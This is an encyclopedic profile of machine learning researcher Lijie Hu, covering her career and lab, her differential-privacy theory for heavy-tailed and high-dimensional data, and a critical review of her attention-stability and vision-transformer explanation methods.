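# Lijie Hu: from differential privacy to explainable AI

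## Education, the PRADA Lab and the post at MBZUAI

Lijie Hu is an assistant professor of machine learning at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. She works on explainable AI, which covers methods for showing why a model gave an output or what happens inside it. She studied mathematics in Beijing and received her doctorate in 2025 from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. Her first research there was on how to learn from personal records without exposing the people in them. Since about 2024, a growing share of her papers has dealt with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and with using knowledge of their internals to correct them.

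The early work on personal records uses differential privacy, which guarantees that a computation's output would be almost equally likely if one person's data were changed or removed. Suppose a hospital publishes the average blood pressure of its patients. Anyone who knows every reading but one can work out the missing reading from the exact average. If the hospital adds enough random noise before publishing, this no longer works, because records without that patient could have produced nearly the same number. Unlike deleting names from a file, differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds however much an outsider already knows. More noise hides people better but makes the answer less accurate. Rushil Thareja, a doctoral student at MBZUAI, describes the extreme case in MBZUAI's *Keeping secrets with differential privacy* (2026), where he says that for maximum privacy "you could simply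 remove all the information from a document", but then the document is of no use.

An explanation of a model, such as a heat map laid over an X-ray or a list of the words that most influenced a verdict on a text, can look convincing and still be wrong about the model. If a model recognised pneumonia by a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays, a heat map that highlighted the lungs instead of the label would satisfy a doctor but misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. It is hard to measure because nobody has a correct account of the computation to compare the explanation with. Hu makes faithfulness the defining feature of what she calls usable explainable AI, meaning explanations good enough to offer to people as a service.

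### From Beijing to KAUST

According to KAUST, Hu received a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Minzu University of China in 2018 and a master's in mathematics from Renmin University of China in 2020. The 2018 date may be a year late, because her 2024 web page, *Lijie Hu*, lists a Beijing award for graduates in 2017 and a job as a calculus teaching assistant at Renmin from that autumn. *Lijie Hu*, an early biography on the conference-talk site Underline, gives the master's subject more narrowly as probability and statistics.

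From March to June 2019 she was a visiting student at the University of Salerno in Italy, with Giuseppe Fenza and Carmen De Maio. She wrote a paper with both of them on reasoning from uncertain evidence, which has little to do with her later publications. She interned at NEC Laboratories China, part of the Japanese electronics company NEC, from July 2020 to January 2021, and started her doctorate at KAUST in spring 2021.

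From February to December 2022, she was a remote visiting student with Lichao Sun at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania. From June to August that year, she was also in Germany, working with Ivan Habernal at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Sun co-authored her first paper on explanations, which came out in November 2022 as a preprint (a paper posted before a journal or conference publishes it). Two months later, she and Habernal were among the co-authors of a survey of differentially private language models. From June to October 2023, she was an intern at Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, where her mentor was Lu Yu, who also became a regular co-author. She helped teach KAUST's machine learning course in the spring terms of 2022, 2023 and 2024.

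On 7 July 2025 Hu defended her thesis, *Towards Usable and Useful Explainable AI*.

### The PRADA Lab

Hu did her doctorate in the Provable Responsible AI and Data Analytics (PRADA) Lab, which gives 2021 as its founding year and Di Wang as its head. Wang's training partly explains why a student of explainable AI has also proved several privacy theorems. He took degrees in mathematics at Shandong University and the University of Western Ontario, then a doctorate in computer science at the State University of New York at Buffalo in 2020. His 2022 curriculum vitae, *Di Wang*, lists his dissertation as *Some Fundamental Machine Learning Problems in the Differential Privacy Model*. As a doctoral student he spent a summer at Harvard's Privacy Tools Project and at Boston University with Adam Smith, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and a spring at a data privacy programme in Berkeley.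 He arrived at KAUST in January 2021, and Hu and another student, Zihang Xiang, started under him the same month.

Explanation was on Wang's agenda from the beginning. When Murphy interviewed him for KAUST on his arrival, Wang said he wanted learning algorithms that were private, fair, explainable and robust as well as accurate, with rigorous mathematical guarantees. So Hu was still working within her supervisor's programme when she moved towards explanations.

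PRADA works on privacy, interpretability, fairness and adversarial robustness (resistance to tampered inputs). It also applies machine learning to optics, healthcare and materials. On his current home page, *Di Wang*, Wang groups most of this work under one aim, controlling what a model has memorised, and divides it into data, concepts and knowledge. Data includes differential privacy and unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen information. Explainability falls under concepts. Knowledge includes knowledge editing, which means changing single facts in a trained language model without retraining it. Hu has published in all three areas.

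The lab is mid-sized and well funded. Around September 2024 it had 19 people besides Wang: one visiting professor, four postdoctoral researchers, nine doctoral students, three more from partner institutions, and two master's students. KAUST gave Wang a baseline grant of $1.6 million for 2021 to 2026, and a joint grant of $1.05 million for private learning from biomedical data began in 2022. In a call for doctoral students to start in 2025, PRADA Lab promised every member at least one personal server with two professional graphics cards.

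Hu's early biography places her in a lab with another name, PART, for Privacy-Awareness, Responsibility and Trustworthy. Murphy reported that Wang had come to lead PART, and Wang's 2022 curriculum vitae lists him as its director. PART and PRADA share a head, a founding year and some students, so they are almost certainly one group under two names. Wang and Hu switched to the name PRADA at some point between 2022 and 2024, the year Hu used it on her web page. In October 2026, KAUST's *Profiles*, on the lab's official site, still used the name PART and listed Hu among the doctoral students, more than a year after her defence.

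### The move from privacy to explanation

Hu's descriptions of herself show fairly well when she changed fields. In her early biography, from her second year at KAUST (about 2022), she listed explainable AI first, then algorithms for differential privacy and trustworthy language processing, although nearly all her published work at KAUST up to then was about privacy. In 2024 she gave two interests, "Explainable AI and Privacy-preserving AI", but her stated goal concerned only explanations: faithful systems that users understand easily and that hold up in varied conditions. The biography for her thesis defence in July 2025 still listed both fields, but her current home page lists only explainable AI.

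MBZUAI's faculty page, *Lijie Hu*, keeps both, but its text follows the 2025 KAUST biography almost phrase for phrase and was probably carried over from it. Her home page is therefore a better guide to what she now wants to be known for.

Her first preprint from her KAUST years, in July 2021, is about private optimization. Her first on explanations followed in November 2022, and her last on differential privacy listed in the bibliography dblp is from October 2024, so she worked on both for about two years. She has since continued to work on privacy in a looser sense. One of her 2026 papers is about finding the neurons through which a language model leaks personal information when someone queries it in a different language from its training data. The method comes from the study of a model's internals and does not guarantee differential privacy.

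### Honours, a grant and service

According to Hu, her 2022 paper on private optimization was invited to a special issue of the journal *ACM Transactions on Database Systems* on the best of PODS, a leading conference on database theory. Her KAUST and MBZUAI biographies say less precisely that her research was recognised as "Best of PODS 2022", which sounds like a prize. Wang, a co-author, lists the same invitation among his awards. In January 2026, dblp listed no article by Hu in that journal.

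KAUST also put Hu on its Dean's List in 2022, 2024 and 2025. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, named her a top reviewer in 2023, and she was elected to the student committee of the AI association AAAI in February 2024. In *Selected Publications*, Hu marks one paper as a spotlight at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, a distinction she says went to about 3.5% of submissions, and five as oral presentations between 2023 and 2025. She was first or joint first author of the spotlight paper and two of the five orals.

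In May 2023 Hu and Wang won $53,326 from the SDAIA-KAUST Center of Excellence in Data Science and AI, which KAUST runs with the Saudi data and AI authority. The grant was for a 2024–2025 project called "Towards Faithful Transformers and Attention Mechanisms". Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and attention is the set of weights that determine how much each part of the input counts. The grant was small compared with Wang's other grants, but it was for work on explainable AI and named Hu as co-principal investigator while she was still a student.

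She began taking on more senior reviewing roles within weeks of her defence. In August 2025 she became an area chair for two machine learning conferences, ACML 2025 and the much larger ICLR 2026. An area chair oversees the reviewers of a batch of papers and recommends which to accept. In October she took on the same role at ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main language-processing conferences.

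### Abu Dhabi

Neither Hu nor MBZUAI gives the month she took up the post. She most likely started in the second half of 2025, since her defence was in July and she counts her first doctoral students from 2025.

In *Team*, Hu lists three of them, one enrolled at KAUST under her and Wang jointly. She also lists seven visiting students and research assistants, and ten doctoral students who collaborate with her from other universities in China, South Korea, Australia and the United States. Hu mentored students before she had her own group. The earliest of her ten alumni began in April 2023, during the third year of Hu's own doctorate, and most of the ten have gone on to doctoral programmes. One of them, Shu Yang, came from the University of Macau in August 2023, moved to KAUST for a doctorate and is now Hu's most frequent co-author in language processing after Wang.

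*Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026), the group's first paper of 2026, appeared in January. It is about correcting models that first predict concepts people can name and then derive their answers from those concepts. Hu is the last and corresponding author, responsible for the paper. Ten more papers followed at ACL and EMNLP, the two largest conferences on language processing. Their subjects range from steering, which means adjusting a model's internal activations while it runs, to the tendency of video models to agree with users even when the video contradicts them.

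### Co-authors, venues and the last place in the author line

Hu shares her name with a radio engineer, and some listings mix up their papers. The dblp page *Lijie Hu*, in the version of 28 January 2026, lists 45 conference and journal papers. Ten of them, on mobile networks, error-correcting codes and antennas, are by the engineer, who was publishing in 2010, before Hu started university. An older KAUST profile of Hu also lists a 2020 paper on hypersonic aerodynamics. This may well be another mix-up, and KAUST's newer profile leaves the paper out.

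Without the radio papers 35 remain:

| Type of venue | Papers by venue | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and AI conferences | AAAI 3, ICML 3, ICLR 2, NeurIPS 1, AISTATS 1, ALT 1, ECAI 1, ECML-PKDD 1 | 13 |
| Language-processing conferences | ACL 4, EMNLP 3, EACL 1, NAACL 1 | 9 |
| Other conferences and workshops | ACM Multimedia 3, PODS 1, ICRA (robotics) 1, PAKDD (data mining) 1, GeoPrivacy workshop 1 | 7 |
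| Journals | *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* 2, *Journal of Machine Learning Research* 2, two others 1 each | 6 |

Several papers from late 2025 had not reached dblp by then, among them one at NeurIPS and one at the computer vision conference ICCV.

Wang is a co-author of 26 of the 35. His share is similar in a newer count that covers only language processing. The ACL Anthology, the field's archive, had 21 papers on its author page *Lijie Hu* on 19 November 2026, up from 14 in June. Wang is on 16 of the 21, compared with 12 of the 14 in June. His share is falling, from ten of the 11 papers from 2024 and 2025 to six of the ten from 2026. Shu Yang is on eight of the 21, and Muhammad Asif Ali and Mengdi Li are on three each. Ali was a postdoctoral researcher in Wang's group from January 2023 to August 2024, according to PRADA Lab.

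The order of names on Hu's papers changed faster. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it or leads the group, though some teams ignore this custom. dblp lists 19 preprints by Hu from January to July 2025, with Wang last on 17 and Hu last on none. It lists seven from August to December, and Hu is last on six. The switch came in the month after her defence. Wang is second to last on all six, so the switch does not mean that they had stopped working together.

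The same break appears slightly later in the Anthology, since conferences publish papers months after the preprints. Hu is last author on none of her 11 papers there from 2024 and 2025, but on four of the ten from 2026. All four appeared in Findings, the companion volume for papers that pass review but are not selected for the main programme. The other six appeared in the main programme and have a different last author, who is Wang on four of them.

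Author order also understates what Hu did as a student. On her own publication list, she marks herself as corresponding author of seven papers that first came out before her defence, starting with one at ICLR 2024. Most of them have a student she mentored as first author. By that measure, she had been supervising research for two years before she began to appear as last author.

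## Learning from private data

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same randomized algorithm A, one on a data set D and one on a data set D′ that differs from D in a single person's record. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any output, to a factor of about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. δ is a small allowance for outputs that break this limit. It has to be well below 1/n, where n is the number of people, because an algorithm that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure.

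### What noise costs

The mean of 1,000 numbers can be published with differential privacy by clipping each number to the range from −10 to 10 (anything outside moves to the nearer end) and adding random noise to the mean. Replacing one number changes it by at most 20 after clipping, so the mean shifts by at most 20/1,000 = 0.02. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution of scale 0.02, whose density falls by a factor of e with every 0.02 of distance from the centre. Since the means before and after the replacement are at most 0.02 apart, no published value is more than e times as likely under one as under the other, and ε is 1. In general, the scale is the largest possible shift divided by ε. Lowering ε to 0.1 would raise the scale to 0.2, while using 100,000 numbers at ε = 1 would lower it to 0.0002.

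The choice of clipping range did not matter in this example. Suppose instead that the numbers are 1,000 hospital bills, 999 of them for $5,000 and one for $5 million. The true mean is about $10,000, but clipping at $10,000 lowers it to about $5,000. A range of ±$5 million leaves the large bill unchanged but raises the noise scale to $10,000, as large as the mean. The analyst also cannot set the bound to the largest bill, because the bound would then reveal that bill.

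Heavy-tailed data, in which rare values are huge, are common in finance and biomedicine. Some assumption about such data is unavoidable, and the usual one limits a moment, for instance by requiring that the squared values average at most τ. Clipping values at a bound B then distorts the mean by at most τ/B, and the noise has scale 2B/(nε) for n people. A larger B reduces the distortion but increases the noise, and the two balance when B is about √(τnε), which leaves an error of about √(τ/(nε)). Halving this error takes four times as many people, while halving the noise for data with a fixed range takes twice as many. Tao, Wu and colleagues proved in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Sparse Learning with Heavy-tailed Data Revisited* that no private method can improve on this rate for a single mean.

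### More dimensions than samples

Training a model repeats this problem many times. For each record, the algorithm computes a gradient, a list of d numbers that shows how to change each of the model's d parameters to reduce the error on that record. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the parameters slightly. Most private methods before 2020 relied on a fixed limit on the size of any gradient. Linear regression with heavy-tailed features has no such limit, so the proof of privacy fails.

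Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2020) made the first general study of this case in *On Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy-tailed Data*. They estimated the mean of each gradient coordinate with a method that resists extreme values, then added noise to all d coordinates. They measured excess risk, which is how much worse the private model does on new data than the best possible model. For convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima, they reported an excess risk of about d^(2/3)/(nε²)^(1/3). Such a bound is of little use for genetic data, where d can be in the tens of thousands and n in the hundreds.

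In *High Dimensional Differentially Private Stochastic Optimization with Heavy-tailed Data*, accepted for PODS 2022, Hu, Ni and colleagues (2021) wanted the error to depend on the number of dimensions, d, only through its logarithm, which is about 10 when d is 20,000. This requires restricting the model so that either its parameters lie in a polytope (a region with flat sides and corners) or only s of them are nonzero. The algorithm can then privately choose a few directions that matter instead of publishing d noisy numbers.

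For the polytope, the algorithm splits the data into batches and uses one per step. It divides each gradient coordinate by a chosen scale and passes it through a function that equals x − x³/6 between −√2 and √2 and is constant outside that range, so no record can contribute more than about 0.94 times the scale. It also multiplies each value by a random factor and averages over that factor with an exact formula, which smooths the estimate but adds no privacy. The exponential mechanism then provides the privacy by picking one corner of the polytope at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with how well the corner matches the downhill direction. The model moves part of the way towards that corner. If the polytope is the set of parameters whose absolute values sum to at most 1, it has 2d corners, and the error added by choosing among them privately grows only with the logarithm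 of 2d. Each person's record is used in only one step, so the whole run is purely ε-private.

LASSO, a form of linear regression with the same limit on the parameters, allows a simpler approach. Hu and colleagues clip the features and responses themselves, then use all the data at every step. The privacy losses from the steps add up, but under (ε, δ)-privacy they grow slowly enough to give a better rate.

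For sparse linear regression, they also clip the data, take an ordinary gradient step and then apply a procedure called peeling. In each of s rounds, peeling adds Laplace noise to the size of every entry and picks the largest one not yet chosen. It then adds fresh noise to the chosen entries and sets the rest to zero. The proof requires a starting point already close to the true parameters, which is a demanding condition in practice. Their last algorithm drops this condition and covers other sparse models, such as regularized logistic regression, by combining peeling with the softened gradients from the polytope method, but it makes stronger assumptions about the shape of the loss.

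| Problem | Moments assumed bounded | Privacy | Excess risk, without minor factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth convex loss on a polytope | Second, of each gradient coordinate | ε | (log d)^(1/3) / (nε)^(1/3) |
| LASSO | Fourth, of features and response | (ε, δ) | (log d)^(4/5) / (nε)^(2/5) |
| Sparse linear regression | Fourth, of features and response | (ε, δ) | s² · log² d / (nε) |
| Other sparse models | Second, of each gradient coordinate | (ε, δ) | s^(3/2) · log d / (nε) |

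Heavy tails still weaken the guarantee. On a polytope, a hundred times more data lowers the first bound by a factor of 4.6, compared with 10 for the best purely private method on well-behaved data. Using the method also requires knowing the limit on the moments in advance, and analysts rarely know it for real data.

#### How close to optimal

Hu and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the error of any private algorithm for estimating a sparse mean. They constructed a family of distributions whose means are well separated but which a private algorithm cannot reliably tell apart, so its estimate must be far off for some of them. The bound is proportional to the smaller of s·log d and log(1/δ), divided by nε. They concluded from this that their last algorithm is optimal up to a factor of about √s.

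That conclusion holds only when s·log d is smaller than log(1/δ). In one of their test settings, with 50,000 samples and 20 non-zero parameters, log(1/δ) is about 12, while s·log d is already 92 at 100 dimensions. The true gap could therefore be much wider than √s. Tao and colleagues later gave a higher lower bound, proportional to √(s·log d·log(1/δ)), and put the gap at a factor of s. Their proof uses an inequality for concentrated differential privacy, which is stricter than (ε, δ)-privacy, so it does not establish the bound for every (ε, δ)-private algorithm. The 2021 paper gives no lower bound for LASSO or the general polytope problem under heavy tails.

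#### The experiments

On artificial data with log-normal features, the polytope algorithm had almost the same error with 200 dimensions as with 800. Its excess risk fell from 0.14 to 0.03 as the sample grew from 10,000 to 90,000, faster than the guaranteed rate. The LASSO algorithm did worse in the same setting despite its better guaranteed rate, and Hu and colleagues suspected that large constants hidden in the bound were the cause.

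The real data are a weak test of the paper's main claim. All four sets have far more samples than dimensions, from 60,021 blog posts with 281 features to 583,249 Twitter records with 77. Results on them were also unstable. The paper's explanation is that the data may violate its assumptions, or that their second moment is hard to estimate.

### Corrections and better rates

Kamath, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Improved Rates for Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Data*, found that the low-dimensional paper of 2020 had understated the effect of the dimension, and confirmed the error after contacting the paper's authors. With the correction, the excess risk for convex losses grows with d instead of d^(2/3). For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, it grows with d³ instead of d². Kamath and colleagues also gave a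 method for the strongly convex case whose privacy error grows with d^(3/2) under bounded second moments, and proved that this is nearly the best possible.

In a 2022 paper at the AI conference IJCAI, Tao and colleagues, including Wang, studied a case the PODS paper had left open, in which even the second moment is infinite. They assumed only a bounded moment of order 1 + v, for some v between 0 and 1. Instead of softening large gradient values, they set all values beyond a threshold to zero. Their error for sparse models is about s^((1+2v)/(1+v)) · (log d/(nε))^(2v/(1+v)). At v = 1 this is exactly the PODS rate, so the paper extends the earlier result to heavier-tailed data without improving it where it already applied.

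Wang's lab supplied the missing test with more dimensions than samples in *Differentially Private Sparse Linear Regression with Heavy-tailed Responses* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which assumes well-behaved features and allows only the responses to be heavy-tailed. One of its two methods uses the absolute error instead of the squared error, so an extreme response influences the model no more than a moderate one. Under mild conditions on the noise, this method's error bound does not depend on how heavy the tails are. The team tried both methods on a cancer data set with 59 samples and 14,342 features. The mean absolute error was 2.34 with the absolute-error method and 2.40 with the other, compared with 2.72 for a private method designed for light tails and 2.07 without privacy. Each method selected five genes. The absolute-error method shared two of them with the non-private analysis,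 the other new method shared three, and the light-tailed method shared one.

Researchers outside the lab have mostly studied the case without sparsity. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (Asi, Liu and Tian, 2024) gave the first rates for general convex losses that are optimal up to logarithmic factors, with a privacy error that depends on √d/(nε). Its rates are hard to compare directly with those in the PODS paper because it limits the length of the whole gradient, whereas the PODS paper limits each coordinate. The optimal rate under pure privacy was unknown until April 2026, when Lowy (2026) showed in *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* that d/(nε) replaces √d/(nε). The standard method of clipping gradients and adding noise does not reach this rate. Lowy instead replaces each person's loss with a version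 whose slope never exceeds a set limit, and optimizes that. Both errors grow with a power of d rather than its logarithm, so Lowy's bound becomes useless once d exceeds about nε, and the bound of Asi and colleagues once d exceeds about (nε)². Neither replaces the PODS bounds for sparse models with far more parameters than people.

### Private language models

Hu's work on text began with a survey, *Differentially Private Natural Language Models*, which she wrote with Ivan Habernal, her host in Darmstadt, and with Lei Shen and Wang. It sorts the methods into three families according to where the noise goes:

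- **Gradients.** The trainer clips each example's gradient and adds noise at every step. This protects the training texts, and the finished model can answer any number of questions without further loss of privacy.
- **Word embeddings.** An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a word. Adding noise to it before the text leaves the user's device protects the text even from the company that runs the model.
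- **Ensembles.** Several models learn from separate parts of the data and vote on each answer, with noise added to the count. One person's text can change only one vote.

*Private Language Models via Truncated Laplacian Mechanism*, by Tianhao Huang, Tao Yang, Habernal, Hu and Wang, belongs to the embedding family. Ordinary Laplace noise has no upper limit, so it occasionally moves a word's embedding far from any word of similar meaning. Truncated Laplace noise stays within a fixed bound. In the example of the 1,000 clipped numbers, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise would never exceed about 0.23. Because of the bound, a few outputs are possible under one data set and impossible under the other. Pure privacy doesn't allow this, so a nonzero δ is needed to cover those outputs. Others had studied this noise for single numbers. The researchers extended it to embeddings with many dimensions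 and proved that its variance is lower than that of earlier methods for private embeddings.

Whatever its distribution, noise on single words leaves the length of a text and the order of its words intact, and these may still reveal who wrote it. People also write many messages. If each one is protected separately at ε = 0.1, the guarantee for someone who has written a hundred can weaken to ε = 10. *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails* (Lowy, November 2026) gave optimal rates, up to logarithmic factors, for protecting everything a user contributes at once. The result needs only about 1/ε users, but it applies to convex losses, which language models do not have.

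### Other privacy papers, and their dates

Hu's remaining privacy papers are also mostly theory. With Jinyan Su and Wang, she obtained faster error rates for private convex optimization on special classes of problems. With Zihang Xiang, Jiabin Liu and Wang, she found nearly optimal rates for the sparse generalized eigenvalue problem, which includes finding the few variables that explain most of the variation in a data set. Another paper shows how to use public data to help fit generalized linear models, such as logistic regression, when people add noise to their own data and send it only once. A fourth gives error guarantees for a private version of expectation maximization, a standard way to fit models with hidden variables.

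Hu lists seven privacy papers dated 2023 or 2024, all later than her first preprint on explanations, from November 2022. She was doing less new privacy work by then than this count suggests, because two of the seven are journal versions of conference papers, and the one on expectation maximization goes back to a 2020 preprint by the same six people. But the survey and the truncated Laplacian paper were new, and both are about language.

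## Making explanations stable and correctable

On her research page, Hu notes that there are many methods for explaining deep learning models but that few researchers have asked "do we truly trust these explainers?", meaning whether the explanations are faithful to the model. Her work on usable XAI aims to make explanations more faithful in terms of stability, controllability and consistency. The other half of her work, useful XAI, uses explanation methods to make large models safer or better, or to study how they behave.

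In her thesis talk, Hu presented the two halves as successive stages of the field. In the years of classical deep learning, researchers mostly wanted explanations that people could understand, delivered as a service. With large language models, they also began to study internal representations and to use what they learned to address problems such as unsafe behaviour. The two halves need different evidence. Researchers can test a tool by checking whether the corrected model behaves better, but a doctor who receives an explanation of a diagnosis usually has no way to check it. In her first papers on usable XAI, Hu looked for the missing evidence in stability.

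### The dispute over attention

An attention layer gives each word of a text a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The model multiplies the numbers that represent each word by that word's weight, adds up the results and bases its answer on the sum. If "horrible" gets a weight of 0.6 in a film review and "film" gets 0.05, a reader might conclude that "horrible" decided the model's verdict.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on a variety of language tasks and rejected it. The weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which track how much the output changes when a word's representation changes slightly. Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that led to the same prediction. If the model makes the same prediction with most of the weight on "film", the weight on "horrible" is unlikely to be the reason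 for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to take in the whole model. They proposed four tests:

- comparing the model with one that weights all words equally
- measuring how much the weights vary between training runs with different random seeds
- plugging the weights into a simpler diagnostic model
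- training a complete model to reach the same predictions with different weights

Such alternative weights did exist, but they performed poorly in the diagnostic model. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier work had not shown that attention is useless as an explanation.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) raised a more practical objection. Saliency methods are designed to score how much each input word mattered, so someone who wants such scores has little reason to use attention instead. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still described the debate as unlikely to end soon.

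### SEAT

Hu's first paper on explanations, *SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), addressed the finding that attention varies between training runs, and added that it also changes after harmless edits to the text. In one example, a model classified "This film is just plain horrible" as negative with 99.9% confidence. Replacing "film" with "movie" and "horrible" with "terrible" changed the prediction to positive, with 59.2% confidence, and also changed the attention heat map.

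SEAT stands for "stable and explainable attention". It replaces the ordinary weights w with new weights w̃ that have to meet three conditions for every text:

1. **Similar predictions.** The prediction based on w̃ differs from the one based on w by at most γ.
2. **Similar explanations.** Of the k words with the largest weights under w, at least a share β are also among the top k under w̃.
3. **Stability.** Adding any disturbance δ of size up to R to w̃ changes the prediction by at most α.

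Training turns these conditions into one quantity to minimize:

D(w̃, w) + λ₁ · max over δ of D(w̃, w̃ + δ) + λ₂ · T(w̃, w).

Here D measures the difference between the predictions from two sets of weights. At each step, the algorithm searches for the most damaging δ, then adjusts w̃ to withstand it. The share of top words that the two sets have in common changes abruptly as words enter or leave the top k, so it has no usable gradient. T replaces it with the average difference between the two sets of weights on their top k words. By default, k is 7, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 1,000, so similarity to the old explanation counts heavily.

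Hu and colleagues compared SEAT with ordinary attention and five methods that add noise or deliberate attacks during training. They used three types of network, the most modern being the transformer BERT, on data sets that included film reviews, hateful posts and emotional messages. In one test they replaced a random word with its closest synonym and measured how far BERT's weights moved, on a scale where 0 means no change. On the Stanford film reviews, the weights moved by 0.315 with ordinary attention and 0.0000016 with SEAT. SEAT hardly reduced accuracy in the main comparison, where its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was never more than 0.008 below that of ordinary attention.

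SEAT is less stable under stronger disturbances. When Hu and colleagues multiplied the noise on the word representations by ten, the weights of one recurrent network moved by 0.028 with SEAT and 0.059 without it. The figures for prediction stability are also hard to interpret, because some exceed 20 even though the distance, as the paper defines it, cannot exceed 1.

#### Stable but wrong

A method that always put all the weight on the first word would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. SEAT's second condition rules this out by keeping the new weights similar to the old ones. But if ordinary attention picks the wrong words, SEAT repeats the mistake. Jain and Wallace and their critics disagreed about whether ordinary attention does pick the wrong words.

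Jain and Wallace had criticized attention because its weights can change while the prediction stays the same. SEAT's third condition requires this for small changes. Hu and colleagues want R to be as large and α as small as possible, and in what they call the ideal case, R is infinite and α is zero. No change to the weights would then affect the prediction, so the weights could not explain it.

Their main evidence that SEAT is faithful as well as stable comes from erasing words. If an explanation correctly identifies the words that matter, the model's confidence should fall when those words are removed and hold when only they remain. For BERT on the Stanford reviews, removing the top words lowered confidence by 0.497 with SEAT but only 0.003 with ordinary attention. Keeping only the top words did not lower confidence with SEAT, but lowered it by 0.310 with ordinary attention. SEAT came first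 or tied for first in every such comparison in the main results.

These tests are directly relevant to faithfulness, but they may not show that SEAT picks better words. Hu and colleagues report that the top words under the old and new weights overlapped by 93% on the same reviews, so the gain probably comes from the modified model relying more heavily on those words. The explanation would still be more faithful, but only to the modified model.

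### Adding noise to images and removing it

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and gives each patch an attention weight, from which software can draw a heat map. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, found that tiny changes to the pixels can move the highlighted area to the wrong part of the image. The same six people had written the SEAT paper. This time they left the model's weights alone and treated the image before it entered the model:

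1. Add random Gaussian noise to every pixel.
2. Remove the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones.
3. Pass the cleaned image to the vision transformer and record its attention and prediction.
4. Repeat with fresh noise and combine the results.

The noise masks small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels, and the diffusion model restores enough of the image for the transformer to use.

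Hu and colleagues call a vision transformer faithful if, for any two images at most R apart, the top k patches largely agree and the predictions are close. Unlike SEAT's definition, this one does not require the explanation to resemble any earlier explanation. They describe faithfulness as completeness plus stability, where completeness means that an explanation covers everything relevant to the prediction. They assume that attention is complete, so they only have to prove stability. Anyone who accepts Jain and Wallace's findings would reject that assumption.

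#### The link to differential privacy

The proof uses the mathematics of differential privacy. It measures the difference between two probability distributions by the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α greater than 1. If two images are at most R apart and both receive Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the divergence between the noisy images is at most

αR²/(2σ²).

No later processing can increase this number, so it also limits how far the attention and the predictions can differ. Averaged attention weights add up to 1, so they can serve as the probabilities of picking each patch. If the probabilities for two images are close enough, few patches can enter or leave the top k.

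Hu and colleagues use the same noise, divergence and rule about later processing as Rényi differential privacy, but they compare two versions of one image instead of two data sets. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover the privacy of the people or pictures in the training data.

The overlap with differential privacy is closest in their proof that no other kind of noise could do much better than Gaussian noise. They treat a single image as a data set with one record and restrict it to a region where any two images are at most R apart. Within that region the method satisfies differential privacy, so a known lower bound on the error of private averages applies to it. Gaussian noise comes within a logarithmic factor of that bound. The privacy guarantee is used only in the proof and would not hide one ordinary photograph among others, because the divergence grows with the square of the distance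 between images.

The guarantee also holds only for attacks much smaller than those in the experiments. By default, the noise has a standard deviation of 8/255 of the full brightness range, and the attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8/255. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so at α = 2 the bound on the divergence is 150,528. If the model gives its first choice a probability of 99% and its second 1%, the theorem guarantees the first choice only up to a divergence of about 3.2. The attacker can move the image more than 200 times as far as that allows, so any robustness to this attack is purely an experimental finding.

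#### What the experiments measured

The method raised the basic vision transformer's accuracy from 82% to 85% under the default attack on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The heat maps matched hand-drawn outlines of the objects on 76% of pixels, up from 73%. Matching the outlines measures whether a heat map looks right to people, not whether it is faithful.

Erasing pixels is a better test. When Hu and colleagues removed the most important pixels first, accuracy averaged over the whole process was 15.29 with the method and 38.13 without it. A lower figure is better here because it means the model relied on those pixels. When they removed the least important pixels first, average accuracy was higher with the method, at 63.23 compared with 48.58.

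The treatment can lower accuracy on clean images, which nobody has attacked. Light noise raised accuracy on these images from 85.22% to 86.35%, but noise of 10/255, slightly above the default, lowered it to 79.59%.

Hu and colleagues also searched for altered images just beyond the distance their theorem guarantees. They found ones that changed the prediction 23% of the time at 1.5 times that distance and 64% at twice the distance, and took this as a sign that the bound is tight. These rates are hard to reconcile with 85% accuracy under the far larger default attack, unless the search used much more noise or a stronger attack.

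### An independent reproduction

Four students at the University of Amsterdam repeated part of the work and confirmed the main experimental trend Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*. In their test of the basic vision transformer under attack, the method raised the share of correctly marked pixels from 73% to 77%, close to the original result.

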